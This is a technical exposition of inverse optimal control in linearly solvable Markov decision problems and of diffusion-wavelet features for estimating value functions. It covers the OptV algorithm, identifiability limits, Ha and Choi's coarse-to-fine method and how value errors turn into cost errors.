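Suppose there is also a state C, and the passive dynamics lead from every state to A, B and C with equal probability. The agent makes 100 recorded moves, none of them to C. The derivative for v(C) is the number of observed arrivals, which is zero, minus the number predicted, which is always positive. It is therefore negative for every value of v(C), so raising v(C) always improves the fit, and the cost of C grows without bound during the search.

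An agent that moves to C 1% of the time has a 37% chance of never doing so in 100 moves. If it moves to B in 80% of its other moves, the true cost of C is only about 4.4 higher than that of B, but the fit to those 100 moves rules out C entirely.

If a state cannot be reached from any recorded state, its predicted arrivals are also zero, and the data provide no information about its value. In a continuous system divided into thousands of small cells, most cells may have few or no visits. Ha and Choi therefore consider it impossible to compute v over the whole state space from a realistic amount of data without further structure.

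### When the answer is unique

Ordinary MDPs have many cost functions that explain the same policy. According to Dvijotham and Todorov, this "ill-posedness is removed" in linearly solvable problems. To see why, suppose the system can move from x to either y or y'. The policy formula gives

z(y)/z(y') = [π(y|x)/p(y|x)] / [π(y'|x)/p(y'|x)].

The observer knows every term on the right-hand side. If chains of such comparisons connect all the states, the policy determines z up to a constant factor and q up to an additive constant. The argument depends on several assumptions, each supplying information that behaviour does not.

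One assumption is that costs attach only to states. If particular transitions can also have costs, deposits and refunds like those in the earlier example become possible again, and any value function can fit the policy.

The observer must also know the passive dynamics. In the two-state example, if the system moves to B 80% of the time without control, the agent is exerting no control and A and B have equal costs. An observer who wrongly assumes equal passive probabilities will still infer a cost difference of 1.386.

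The scale of the control cost also matters. If the control cost is twice what the observer assumes, the true difference between A and B is 2.77, because the agent incurs twice the control cost to avoid A. The observer can't tell the two cases apart using only records from this one system. Nakano (2021), in *Inverse stochastic optimal controls*, studies the reverse problem, in which the observer knows the state cost and wants to find the weight on control. He gives an example in which the best control is zero whatever the weight, so the observer can't infer the weight from the agent's inaction. He proves that, under certain smoothness conditions, the weight is unique if the agent sometimes uses a non-zero control strictly within the allowed limits.

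Finally, the sets of states reachable from different starting points must overlap enough to link all the states together. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour can't determine the costs when a system passes through groups of states in a fixed rotation, as in the earlier example of the worker's mornings and evenings. The definition of a linearly solvable problem allows such systems.

A similar gap appears in ordinary mechanics. A pendulum's motor and the noise both act on its velocity, and its position changes only through its velocity. Over a very short step, all the states it can reach have practically the same position, so the controller never chooses directly between positions. Suppose the pendulum swings between two stops, and we add a cost proportional to its velocity, positive when it moves right and negative when it moves left. The cost added as it moves right is cancelled as it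 moves back left, so the extra cost doesn't change any policy's long-run average cost. We therefore can't tell from any record of the pendulum's swings whether the extra cost exists.

More generally, one can add the velocity times g'(position) for any smooth function g. This term is the rate at which g(position) changes, so it averages to zero over a long run between the stops. It depends only on the state and is a continuous-time form of potential shaping.

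Uniqueness therefore holds for a robot whose motors and noise can push its position in every direction, but not for every linearly solvable system. Dvijotham and Todorov's tests include pendulums of the kind just described. A grid or a finite time step may spread some probability across neighbouring positions and so give OptV a unique answer, but the choice of answer then comes from the approximation rather than the agent's behaviour. Zhang and Ringh (2023) show in *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators* that identifying the cost is also ill-posed in general for systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, although they can still estimate the agent's control law consistently.

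### The connection with maximum entropy

For a task that ends at a goal, multiplying the optimal transition probabilities together gives the probability of a whole trajectory τ from a starting state x₀:

P(τ|x₀) = p(τ|x₀) exp(−Σ q(x)) / z(x₀).

Here p(τ|x₀) is the probability of the trajectory without control, and the sum runs over its states. The 2008 version of maximum-entropy IRL uses the same formula but omits p(τ|x₀) and replaces z(x₀) with a normalising constant Z. Dvijotham and Todorov conclude that this version solves the inverse problem for a linearly solvable system with uniform passive dynamics, in which every possible next state is equally likely.

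If x has k possible next states, uniform passive dynamics give each a probability of 1/k, and the two formulas agree only if the maximum-entropy state cost is q(x) + log k. In the earlier corridor, the agent splits its choices evenly between a branch with one door and a branch with ten, so maximum-entropy IRL infers an extra cost of log 10 on the second branch. With uniform passive dynamics, OptV infers that the branches cost the same, because an agent that leaves the passive probabilities unchanged incurs no control cost.

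Uniform passive dynamics are usually unrealistic for physical systems. A pendulum falls when left alone, so an observer who ignored gravity would wrongly infer a reward for hanging downwards.

Maximum-entropy IRL is slower than OptV because it has to solve for z at every step of its search. The same is true of Dvijotham and Todorov's second algorithm, OptQ, which searches over q instead of v and reduces to maximum-entropy IRL when the passive dynamics are uniform. L is convex in q as well, and with a separate number for each state, OptQ gives the same answer as OptV.

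### Tests with unlimited data

An ordinary MDP, with actions such as "left" and "right", is not linearly solvable, but one can often approximate it with a problem that is. The method chooses q and p so that imitating each original action costs the same as the action itself. Todorov tried this on a forward problem in which a machine deteriorates and its owner decides how much to spend on repairs. The resulting policy cost 0.9% more than the best one, while a random policy cost 64% more. He had no theoretical bound on the error. In the inverse problem, the costs are unknown, so Dvijotham and Todorov assume the observer knows each action's cost and has to infer only the state costs.

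They tested OptV in this way on square grids with obstacles. The agent chose a neighbouring square and reached it with probability 0.9, and its discount factor was 0.5. The algorithms received the true visiting frequencies, which is equivalent to unlimited data. OptV's policy had a cost 6% above that of the best policy on the size-9 grid and 0.3% above it on the size-40 grid. The methods of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and colleagues recovered the policy exactly but did not recover a cost function. OptV was faster than both of these methods and about 20 times faster than OptQ. Its value function closely resembled the true one. With a discount factor of 0.5, a cost five steps away is weighted at only 3%, so the test is weak evidence about agents that plan far ahead.

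In the next test, a pendulum had to reach the upright position at low speed. Its angle and velocity formed a grid of 70 by 70 states. OptV's policy had an average cost of 13.06, practically the lowest possible, compared with 57.21 for Syed and colleagues' method and 41.15 for Abbeel and Ng's.

These figures exaggerate OptV's advantage at inferring goals. The pendulum task belonged to the class of problems that OptV assumes, and the algorithm received the optimal transition probabilities, so its input already contained the policy it had to recover. To keep the running time manageable, the other two methods were limited to a small set of controls, 70 for Syed and colleagues' method and 10 for Abbeel and Ng's. The test does show that OptV can fit a problem with 4,900 states quickly and accurately when its assumptions hold.

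### Tests with limited data

The last test used 12,000 recorded transitions from a pendulum that acted as a metronome. Its cost was low when it moved at a speed of 2.5 in either direction. OptV did poorly with a lookup table, which stores a separate value for each state, because the table doesn't connect the values of neighbouring states.

Dvijotham and Todorov therefore developed OptVA, which represents v as a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions. For fixed functions, finding the weights is still a convex problem. An outer search then adjusts each function's position and shape. This search is not convex and needs a good starting point, so the algorithm first places the functions where the recorded states cluster. With ten functions in their starting positions, the result only vaguely resembled the true value function, but after adjustment they recovered it quite accurately.

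Adding a function of position to v leaves a pendulum's optimal control unchanged, so the agent's behaviour alone can't explain this success. The limited set of functions or the discretisation must have helped exclude the alternatives. A different set of functions might have given a different cost function that fit equally well.

Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, applied OptV to *C. elegans* worms, which they raised at 20°C and tracked crawling over plates that were warmer at one end. Each state consisted of the temperature and its rate of change. Because data were limited, they kept a table of values but penalised differences between the values of neighbouring states. They describe this penalty as essential, and it reduced the squared error on simulated data by 88.1%.

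For well-fed worms, the inferred desirability was highest at a steady 20°C. The worms favoured warming below that temperature and cooling above it. For starved worms, desirability was lower at 20°C than at the surrounding temperatures. A state that included both temperature and its rate of change predicted the fed worms' movements better than temperature alone. These results fit the worms' observed behaviour, but there was no independent record of their costs.

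Nobody could measure what an uncontrolled worm would do, so the researchers had to choose the passive dynamics. They assumed that the temperature keeps changing at its current rate, with random noise in both the temperature and the rate. They set the amount of noise by testing how well the model predicted held-out data. Without the noise in the temperature, every state a worm could reach in one step would have the same temperature, so its choices could not be used to compare two temperatures directly. The inferred preference for 20°C therefore depends partly on noise that the researchers added to the model.

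Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, compared OptV with their own method on simulated navigation and robot arms. They had to give OptV the true weight of the action penalty because it cannot learn this weight. Even so, OptV had difficulty inferring rewards in parts of the navigation task not covered by the demonstrations, and it could not generalise usefully on a two-joint arm with four state variables. The tasks had no noise, unlike the systems OptV was designed for.

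They attribute the difficulty to the features. A researcher can often guess what an agent cares about, such as a car's distance from the edge of the road, and use this as a feature of the cost. The value function also depends on how the system moves and on what may happen later, so good features for it are harder to guess and do not carry over from one system to another. Dvijotham and Todorov had argued in 2010 that methods based on cost features usually need value features as well, because these methods have to solve the forward problem approximately.

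Later methods still have this requirement. *On a Probabilistic Approach for Inverse Data-Driven Optimal Control* (2023) estimates costs that may change over time, but it also assumes that the expected future cost is a weighted sum of known features. Ha and Choi instead compute the features from the passive dynamics, using diffusion wavelets.

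## Building coarse descriptions of a state space with diffusion wavelets

Diffusion wavelets are functions on a state space, computed from how a system moves when nobody controls it. At fine levels each function covers a few neighbouring states, while at coarse levels one function may cover a whole room. Coifman and Maggioni developed them for graphs and clouds of data points in *Diffusion wavelets* (2006), and Ha and Choi use them as features of the value function. The construction needs a finite list of states and a matrix of transition probabilities, so a continuous system must first be converted into a Markov chain.

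### From a continuous system to a Markov chain

Ha and Choi (2016) describe the conversion in full in *Multiscale Abstraction, Planning and Control using Diffusion Wavelets for Stochastic Optimal Control*, which deals with the forward problem. They begin by scattering a finite number of sample states over the space. This makes it easier than with a grid to control the total number of samples, to put more of them where detail matters, and to handle obstacles with the collision checks that robot planners already use.

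For each sample x, they then need the passive dynamics over a short time h. The earlier normal approximation, with covariance hσ²GGᵀ, breaks down when there are fewer controls than state variables. A pendulum's noise acts only on its velocity, so the formula gives its position no spread at all and the distribution has no density. Ha and Choi instead replace the drift with its linear approximation around x and follow the mean and covariance through the interval:

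dμ/dt = Aμ + c

dΣ/dt = AΣ + ΣAᵀ + BBᵀ

Here A is the matrix of derivatives of f at x, c is f(x) − Ax, B is σG(x), and the calculation starts from μ = x and Σ = 0. Noise in the velocity now feeds into the position. For a frictionless cart with σ = 1 and h = 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.32 for the velocity and 0.018 for the position. The samples have to be close enough together to match the narrow spread in position, or the chain will have almost no other samples it can move to.

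The probability of moving from x to another sample y is

P(y|x) = [N(y)/ψ(y)] / Σ [N(y')/ψ(y')]

where N is the normal density just computed, ψ is the density of the samples, and the sum runs over all samples y'. Suppose a robot with no drift has one neighbouring sample 0.1 to its left and two, almost on top of each other, 0.1 to its right. Without ψ, a chain on these three neighbours would move right two-thirds of the time, an average shift of 0.033 per step that the real robot does not have. Dividing by the density gives the two crowded samples half the weight each and removes the false drift.

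The formula in Ha and Choi's inverse paper omits ψ. Their test took the same number of samples from every room, which limits the error this causes. If the samples were badly clumped, an observer would mistake the false drift for passive dynamics and infer costs to explain why the agent resists it.

The last step cuts off the tails of each normal distribution. A chain with 2,500 states has 6.25 million transition probabilities, nearly all of them tiny. Keeping only the 50 most likely successors of each state leaves 125,000.

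### What a long random walk forgets

If two people wander at random from opposite corners of a room, their likely positions after a few seconds depend on their starting corners, but after several minutes the corners hardly matter. If a narrow door leads to a second room, the room they started in matters for much longer.

In *A Multiscale Framework for Markov Decision Processes using Diffusion Wavelets*, Maggioni and Mahadevan (2006) point out two kinds of redundancy in random walks on a state space. Nearby starting points lead to almost the same distribution after many steps, so there is no need to store one for each. The distributions after t steps also determine those after 2t steps, so it is enough to store the distributions after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on steps.

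T, the transpose of P, is the matrix whose column m gives the distribution one step after starting from state m. If T is symmetric, any difference between starting points can be written as a sum of eigenfunctions of T, and after t steps each eigenfunction's part has been multiplied by λ^t, where λ is its eigenvalue. If we treat anything below a chosen precision ε as zero, we need roughly as many functions as there are eigenvalues with λ^t ≥ ε, and this number falls as t grows.

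### The algorithm

Coifman and Maggioni's algorithm finds these functions without computing any eigenvalues. It starts with T₀ = T and one function per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. It gets from level j to level j + 1 as follows:

1. It goes through the columns of T_j and subtracts from each one whatever the functions already chosen can reproduce. If the remainder is longer than ε, the program scales it to length 1 and keeps it as a *scaling function* of the new level. Φ is the matrix whose columns are these functions.
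2. It squares the matrix and rewrites it in terms of the new functions: T_{j+1} = Φᵀ T_j² Φ. One application of T_{j+1} stands for 2^{j+1} steps of the original chain.
3. It does the same subtraction on the columns of I − ΦΦᵀ, which contain everything the new functions cannot reproduce. The results are the *wavelet functions* for the detail lost at this level.

The program stores each new function as a combination of functions from the level below, so multiplying the stored matrices expresses the new function in terms of the original states. Ha and Choi call each scaling function an abstract state. By level j, the algorithm has applied T a total of 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^{j−1} = 2^j − 1 times. The scaling functions at that level span, to within about jε, everything that 2^j − 1 steps of the chain can produce.

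The order of the columns matters in step 1, because repeated subtraction can spread a function over the whole space. Coifman and Maggioni first take columns that do not overlap, which need no subtraction from one another. They then add columns that straddle the gaps, in successive layers of wider functions. Most of the resulting functions are smooth bumps, though some also oscillate. Coifman and Maggioni describe the choice of functions as "quite arbitrary" as long as it keeps the matrices sparse. The chain and ε largely determine the space the functions span, but a different column order would give different functions.

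The states can be things other than places, such as documents. Coifman and Maggioni also ran the algorithm on 1,047 *Science News* articles, with a random walk that tended to move between articles that used similar words. One scaling function at level 3 covered articles about dinosaurs, and one at level 4 covered articles about fossils in general.

### Two rooms with two states each

Suppose states a and b are in one room and c and d are in another. The uncontrolled system moves as follows.

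| From | To a | To b | To c | To d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| b | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| c | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| d | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Let ε be 0.01. The columns of T for a and b are identical, because a single step erases all trace of where in the room the system began. The program keeps the column for a, finds nothing new in b, keeps what is new in c and finds nothing new in d. Level 1 therefore has two scaling functions, whose values in a, b, c and d are

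(0.707, 0.707, 0.014, 0.014) and (−0.014, −0.014, 0.707, 0.707).

Apart from the small entries, these represent the two rooms. The compressed matrix T₁ has diagonal entries of about 0.96, the probability of being in the same room two steps later, and off-diagonal entries of about 0.04, the probability of being in the other room. Two wavelet functions, (0.707, −0.707, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.707, −0.707), hold the detail lost in compression. Each describes the difference between the two states in one room.

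The eigenvalues of T are 1, 0.96, 0 and 0. The zeros belong to the differences within rooms, and 0.96 belongs to the difference between rooms, which fades slowly. Level 6 corresponds to 63 steps, after which 0.96⁶³ = 0.076 of that difference is left, so the level keeps two functions. Level 7 corresponds to 127 steps, which leave only 0.006. This is below ε, so one function remains, with the value 0.5 in every state, and the difference between rooms becomes a wavelet function. (The pseudo-code scales every function back to length 1 at each level. A program that followed it literally would not drop the difference until level 8.)

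Keeping the wavelets preserves all the information. Suppose the future costs from the four states are 3, 1, 7 and 5. The level 7 function can represent only their average, 4. Adding the wavelet for the difference between rooms gives 2, 2, 6 and 6, which is also the best approximation possible with the two scaling functions of levels 1 to 6. The two wavelets for differences within rooms then add or subtract 1 from each value to recover the original costs.

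The level at which a distinction disappears depends on both the chain and ε. Maggioni and Mahadevan work through a similar example, with four states in a line and a weak link in the middle. With ε = 10⁻¹⁰, the algorithm keeps all four functions up to level 5, two from level 6 to level 9, and one at level 10. With ε = 0.01, the last two functions would merge at level 7.

The level at which rooms or groups of rooms appear also depends on the time step. Ha and Choi tested the method on a plan of 25 rooms in five groups of five, with 100 samples in each room. With h = 0.01, the scaling functions looked roughly like single rooms at level 8 and like groups of rooms at level 12. In their inverse paper, where h is 0.1, rooms appear at level 3 and groups at level 8. A step ten times as long should lower both levels by log₂ 10, or about 3.3, but they fell by 5 and 4. Ha and Choi matched functions to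 rooms by eye, and the functions spread gradually, so there is no exact level at which one begins to match a room.

### Compared with eigenfunctions

Before diffusion wavelets, Mahadevan proposed using the eigenfunctions of the graph Laplacian as features. For a symmetric chain, the normalised Laplacian is I − T, so it has the same eigenfunctions as T. In the two-room example, the first two are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5). These two eigenfunctions can represent exactly the same functions as the two scaling functions of level 1.

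More generally, for symmetric T, the scaling functions at one level span almost the same space as the eigenfunctions that have not yet faded, so a value function built only from coarse scaling functions will fit about as well as one built from the same number of eigenfunctions. In practice, they differ because eigenfunctions spread over the whole space. Changing the weight of (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) changes the value in both rooms, whereas each scaling function acts almost entirely on one. Any gain in accuracy has to come from the wavelets, which can add detail in one place without disturbing the rest.

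Maggioni and Mahadevan's test shows how large that gain can be. They took two rooms joined by a door, with different rewards in two opposite corners, so the value function had a sharp peak at each reward and was fairly flat elsewhere. They approximated it with the 30 best eigenfunctions and with the 30 best wavelet packets. The true function rises well above 100. The wavelet packets reproduced that height, while the eigenfunctions reached less than 35. A sharp peak affects only the wavelets that overlap it, and their number grows with the logarithm of the number of states. It affects nearly all the eigenfunctions, so keeping only 30 flattens the peak and causes errors far from it.

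The test favoured wavelets in two ways. First, it used wavelet packets, which come from splitting the wavelet spaces further and give a larger stock of functions to choose from. Bremer, Coifman and colleagues (2006) developed them in *Diffusion wavelet packets* because many applications need something more versatile than wavelets. Ha and Choi use plain wavelets. Second, Maggioni and Mahadevan picked the best 30 functions of each type by comparing all of them with the exact value function. In an inverse problem the value function is unknown, so an observer has to choose wavelets on other grounds.

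Mahadevan and Maggioni, in *Value Function Approximation with Diffusion Wavelets and Laplacian Eigenfunctions*, compared the wavelets with the eigenfunctions on another pair of rooms, with 630 states. For a randomly moving agent, the value function was steep near the goal and almost flat elsewhere. The eigenfunctions produced ripples across the flat part, and the wavelets did much better. For the optimal policy, the value function was smooth everywhere. The eigenfunctions did much better than before, but the wavelets still had the smaller error.

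Results were less consistent when a program had to learn a policy using the features. On a chain of 50 states with rewards in two of them, Mahadevan and Maggioni counted the states where the learned policy chose the wrong action and averaged the counts over five runs. The averages were 3.8, 3 and 2 with 5, 15 and 25 eigenfunctions, and 2.4, 4.8 and 0.6 with 5, 14 and 19 diffusion functions. Maggioni and Mahadevan's longer report describes what appears to be the same experiment but gives 8.2 wrong actions for 19 diffusion functions. They call the growth in error "somewhat puzzling". A better fit to a known value function evidently does not guarantee a better policy when the program must estimate the weights from data.

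### What the construction costs

With n states, directly solving the Bellman equation of a fixed policy takes on the order of n³ operations. Maggioni and Mahadevan state that building the wavelet tree takes on the order of n operations in many cases, but can still take on the order of n³ in general. Once the tree exists, solving the equation for any particular reward also takes on the order of n operations for many problems.

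Maggioni and Mahadevan (2006), in *Fast Direct Policy Evaluation using Multiscale Analysis of Markov Diffusion Processes*, give the conditions for linear cost. From each state, the chain may move only to a few nearby ones, so that the matrix has a small multiple of n non-zero entries. Its steps must also smooth out differences and never magnify them. Finally, the eigenvalues have to fall quickly enough that

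number of eigenvalues with λ^(2^j) ≥ ε is at most c · 2^(−jα) · (log₂ 1/ε)^α

for some constants c and α above zero. The number of functions then shrinks by a factor of about 2^α at each level. For ordinary random motion on a smooth, bounded space with d dimensions, α is d/2. The reason is that a random walk spreads in proportion to the square root of time. Doubling the time makes each bump √2 times as wide in every direction, so 2^(d/2) times fewer bumps can cover the space. On a flat floor, each level needs half as many functions as the one before.

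Maggioni and Mahadevan (2005), in an earlier report with the same title, timed the method on up to 1,125 randomly scattered points in two rooms and a corridor. The matrix at level 4 was about a tenth of the original size, and the level 5 matrix was about a fifth the size of the level 4 matrix. The time to solve for a new reward grew slowly and linearly with the number of points, while a standard iterative solver sometimes failed to converge. They acknowledge that this comparison excludes the time to build the tree. When they asked for fewer than about eight digits of precision, the standard solver was faster.

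Building the tree is therefore worthwhile mainly for someone who will use it many times. The linearly solvable inverse problem already avoids solving a Bellman equation for each candidate cost, so Ha and Choi gain little from the fast solver. The tree helps them by leaving fewer weights to fit.

### One tree for every task

The tree depends only on the passive dynamics, the shape of the space and the choice of samples, ε and h, not on rewards or costs. Ha and Choi point out that the same tree can serve many tasks, and they used one for two cost functions in a test with a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors. This is convenient for an inverse problem, where the observer does not know the cost when choosing the features. The tree has to be rebuilt only if the system changes, for instance because someone closes a door.

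But a tree built without regard to the task can discard a distinction that matters to the agent. In the two-room example, a and b merge at level 1. If a contains a hot stove, the agent may take great care to stand in b, yet no combination of scaling functions from any later level can give the two states different values. The observer can distinguish them by including the wavelet function for that room. Random motion quickly erases the difference between a and b because moving between them is easy, regardless of how much the agent cares which one it is in.

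Systems that drift cause a further difficulty, because Coifman and Maggioni assume for most of their theory that T is symmetric. They note that the construction itself does not need symmetry, provided that high powers of T can still be described with few functions. Ha and Choi state that T never lengthens a vector, but this is not true of every Markov chain. In a chain with two states that both always lead to the first, T turns (1, 1) into (2, 0), which is longer.

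Drift also changes the coarsest function. Ha and Choi build their functions from distributions of future states, so the coarsest is the chain's long-run distribution. This is flat in the two-room example, but for a damped pendulum it peaks around hanging straight down. A flat feature would only add a harmless constant to the value function, while the peaked one raises or lowers the value near the bottom position relative to everywhere else. Their room test has no drift and largely avoids both problems.

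### More dimensions need more samples

Compression begins only after the program has a matrix for all the samples. The number of samples needed to keep the same spacing grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does for a grid. Maggioni and Mahadevan worked with two-variable systems. For balancing a pendulum upright, they recorded 2,868 states, built the tree from 900 of them chosen at random, and kept 27 functions. For a car on a hill, they used 1,111 of 18,734 recorded states and 50 functions. The functions have values only at the chosen samples, so Maggioni and Mahadevan averaged over nearby samples to estimate values at the other states.

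A quadrotor has twelve state variables, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. Ha and Choi let a conventional controller handle height and orientation, which left position and velocity in two horizontal directions. In their simplified model the two directions do not affect each other, so they built a separate tree for each direction from 200 grid points. Multiplying every function of one tree by every function of the other gives 40,000 functions on the combined space at level 0 and 1,444 at level 4. The quadrotor still reached its goal with the level 4 functions, but it took detours.

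The saving depends on the two directions being independent. A wall that blocks some combinations of the two positions would make them dependent, so Ha and Choi put the obstacles into the cost function instead of the passive dynamics. The resulting features do not follow the walls, unlike those in the 25 rooms. Maggioni and Mahadevan warn that splitting a system this way does not overcome the problem of dimension, because a general function on the combined space may still need very many features.

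## Solving the inverse problem from coarse to fine

Diffusion wavelets give an observer features for the value function without having to guess what the agent wants. Ha and Choi use these features to fit OptV's likelihood in stages. They compare this to a person leaving an office building, who first chooses an exit and whether to take the stairs or the lift, and works out where to put each foot only on the way down. Their method starts with rough values for large regions, adds detail where the demonstrator spends time, and then turns the result into a control signal for a robot.

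### Fitting values at one level

Let Φ_j be the matrix whose columns are the scaling functions of level j, written out as one number per original state. The method approximates the value function as a weighted sum of these functions, v̂ = Φ_j w_j, and looks for the weights w_j that minimise

L(w_j) = aᵀΦ_j w_j + bᵀ log(P exp(−Φ_j w_j)).

This is OptV's function with v̂ in place of v. As before, a and b are the counts of arrivals at and departures from each state. L is convex in v̂, and v̂ is linear in the weights, so L is also convex in the weights.

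The derivative of L with respect to the weight of one scaling function φ shows what a coarse fit achieves. It is

Σ φ(y) [ a(y) − Σ b(x) π̂(y|x) ]

where the outer sum runs over y, the inner sum runs over x, and π̂ is the policy that v̂ implies. The square brackets hold the observed number of arrivals in y minus the predicted number. When every state has its own value, the search tries to bring each of these differences to zero. With scaling functions it can only bring their weighted sums to zero, one sum per function. If φ is a smooth bump over a room, the fitted policy arrives in that room about as often as the demonstrator does, but it may go to quite different places inside. Maximum-entropy IRL matches feature totals in much the same way, except that its features describe rewards rather than values.

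The earlier two-room system is a simple example, with states a and b in one room and c and d in the other. At each step without control, the system stays in the same room with probability 0.98, and it is equally likely to land in either state of the room it ends up in. Suppose a contains a hot stove and b an armchair, and the desirabilities of a, b, c and d are 0.4, 1.6, 1 and 1. The average desirability of the next state, G[z], is then 1 from every state. In the long run, the agent spends 10% of its time in a, 40% in b and 25% in each of c and d.

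At level 1, the scaling functions can represent only one value per room. The agent and the uncontrolled system both make half of their arrivals in each room, so equal values for the two rooms match the arrivals perfectly, and the fit stops there. The fitted model gives the agent no preferences, even though the agent is in b four times as often as in a.

The fitted value of a room can also differ from the average value of its states, because it depends on their average desirability. The true values of a and b are 0.92 and −0.47, which average 0.22, while c and d both have a value of 0. The coarse fit gives the two rooms the same value because the average desirability is 1 in both. It can therefore assign a low cost-to-go to a room with one very good spot, even if most of the room is unpleasant.

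Coarse functions help with states that the demonstrator never visits. With a separate value for every state, an unvisited state's cost grows without bound during the search, as happened with state C in the earlier example. A scaling function ties the unvisited state to its neighbours, so arrivals at those neighbours keep its value finite. If the record contains no arrivals anywhere in the region a function covers, the same problem occurs across the whole region.

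### Using one level to start the next

The functions of level j are combinations of those of level j − 1, so a coarse solution is also a possible solution at the finer level. Ha and Choi multiply the coarse weights by the stored matrix that links the two levels, which expresses the same v̂ in the finer functions. They start the search at level j − 1 from these weights and expect it to finish quickly if v̂ changes little between levels.

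Because L is convex, the starting point affects how long the search takes but not how well the final answer fits. Coarse-to-fine fitting can therefore save computation, but it would not make the answer at the finest level more accurate than a direct fit. Any gain in accuracy has to come from stopping at a coarse level, where the model has fewer weights and is less able to fit noise.

Using fewer weights can greatly reduce the computation. Dvijotham and Todorov minimised L with Newton's method, which solves a system of linear equations at each step, with one unknown per weight. Solving such a system directly takes a number of operations roughly proportional to the cube of the number of weights. Reducing 2,500 weights to 421 therefore cuts this work by a factor of about 200, and reducing them to 25 cuts it by a factor of a million. But the work of evaluating L does not shrink at coarse levels,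 because the formula contains the full matrix P and the program still has to evaluate it on the original states.

### Adding detail where the demonstrator goes

After fitting the scaling functions of some level l, the observer can add wavelet functions to restore detail. Adding all of them would bring back the original problem with one weight per state. Ha and Choi therefore rank the wavelets by a score,

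s = bᵀ|Ψ|,

where the columns of Ψ are the wavelets and the bars mean that every entry loses its minus sign. The score is high when a wavelet is large in states that the demonstrator often leaves. The observer adds the wavelets with the highest scores and solves the larger problem.

There are two reasons to use this rule. First, an optimal agent spends most of its time in a small part of the space, so errors elsewhere rarely affect its behaviour. Second, the record has the most data about places the demonstrator often visits, so the observer can estimate fine detail there more reliably. Dvijotham and Todorov used similar reasoning when they placed OptVA's bell-shaped functions where the recorded states cluster.

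However, the score measures how often the agent visits a region, not how badly the coarse values fit there. In the two-room example, one wavelet separates a from b and the other separates c from d. The agent spends half its time in each room, so both wavelets score 0.354. Only the first is useful, because the agent has no preference between c and d.

The derivative of L with respect to each wavelet's weight would distinguish them. Under the coarse fit, the predicted share of arrivals is 25% for every state, while the observed shares are 10% for a and 40% for b. The derivative is −0.21 per recorded transition for the first wavelet and zero for the second. A program can calculate the derivative for every unused wavelet from one set of predictions. With little data, some of these derivatives would be large by chance, so a cautious observer might use both measures.

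Once the first wavelet is in the model, the fit recovers the exact values, and the gap between the average values of the two rooms changes from 0 to 0.22. The wavelets are orthogonal to the scaling functions, but L is not a sum of squares, so the best coarse weights still depend on which wavelets are present. The observer therefore has to fit all the weights together instead of keeping the coarse ones fixed.

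The score also favours broad wavelets. Every wavelet has length 1, so one spread evenly over 100 states has entries of 0.1, and one spread over two states has entries of 0.71. If the agent visits all the states equally often, the broad wavelet scores about seven times as much. This may be reasonable, since it restores the larger missing features first, but a hazard that occupies a single state will come late in the ranking. An agent that successfully avoids the hazard also makes few visits near it, which lowers the score further.

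The published formula has two small inconsistencies. Ha and Choi define b as departure counts but describe the score in terms of arrivals, though the two counts are practically the same in a long unbroken record. Their formula also lists the wavelets from level 1 upwards, while the stated number of scores includes those of level 0. They presumably meant to include level 0, since it holds the finest detail, including both wavelets in the two-room example.

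### How errors in the values affect the costs

The observer now has v̂ and can calculate the policy and the state cost from it. The cost formula is hq(x) = c + v(x) + log G[z](x), and it does not treat all errors in v alike. Suppose the fitted values are v + e, where e(x) is the error in state x. The average desirability of the next state becomes

Σ p(x'|x) exp(−v(x') − e(x')) = G[z](x) Σ π\*(x'|x) exp(−e(x')),

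because the optimal policy π\*(x'|x) is p(x'|x) z(x') divided by G[z](x). For small errors, the logarithm of the last sum is approximately minus the average error in the next state. Putting this into the cost formula gives

h dq = dc + e − P\*e

where dq is the error in the cost, P\* is the transition matrix under the agent's control, and P\*e is the average error one step later. The term dc is the same in every state, and behaviour cannot reveal it anyway.

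The cost error therefore depends on how much the value error changes over one step. A smooth error is nearly the same in the next state, so e and P\*e almost cancel. An error that alternates between neighbouring samples averages to about zero after one step, which leaves dq ≈ e/h, or about ten times the value error when h = 0.1.

Suppose a robot on a line moves only through random jitter with σ = 1, and the error in v is a wave that rises and falls by 0.1. The table shows the resulting error in the cost.

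| Length of one wave | Cost error with h = 0.1 | Cost error with h = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.5 |

Shortening the time step h makes little difference to the long waves but makes the short ones worse, up to the limit of 1/h. An observer who shortens h and spaces the samples more closely for a better approximation must therefore also estimate the values more precisely, or the recovered cost will not improve.

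This is awkward for a multiscale method because the formula magnifies the detail that coarse functions cannot represent. Suppose the passive matrix is symmetric, the agent uses little control, and the wavelet tree has precision ε = 0.01. Level 3 then discards patterns that shrink to less than 52% of their size in one step. With h = 0.1, each discarded pattern causes an error in the cost about 5 to 10 times as large as its error in the value. Level 8 also discards some much smoother patterns, for which this ratio may be as low as 0.18.

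This could mislead an observer. Suppose a robot is in a corridor where v rises steadily from one end to the other and the passive dynamics are pure noise. The true state cost is then the same everywhere. A coarse fit might replace the slope with flat sections separated by steps of height 1. Right beside a step, the uncontrolled robot has about an even chance of being on either side a moment later. With h = 0.1, the inferred cost there is 6.2 higher on the upper side, and 3.8 lower on the lower side, than away from the step. This looks like a strip of dangerous ground beside a strip of very attractive ground, when neither exists. Scaling functions are mostly smooth bumps rather than boxes, so the actual distortion would be milder.

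A similar relation holds in ordinary reinforcement learning. The Bellman error is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation when the values are approximate. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) shows that value errors of the same size can produce different Bellman errors, and that equal Bellman errors can come from different value errors. The inverse method chooses the cost that makes the two sides equal, so the mismatch becomes an error in the cost instead of a Bellman error, and an accurate value function does not guarantee an accurate cost.

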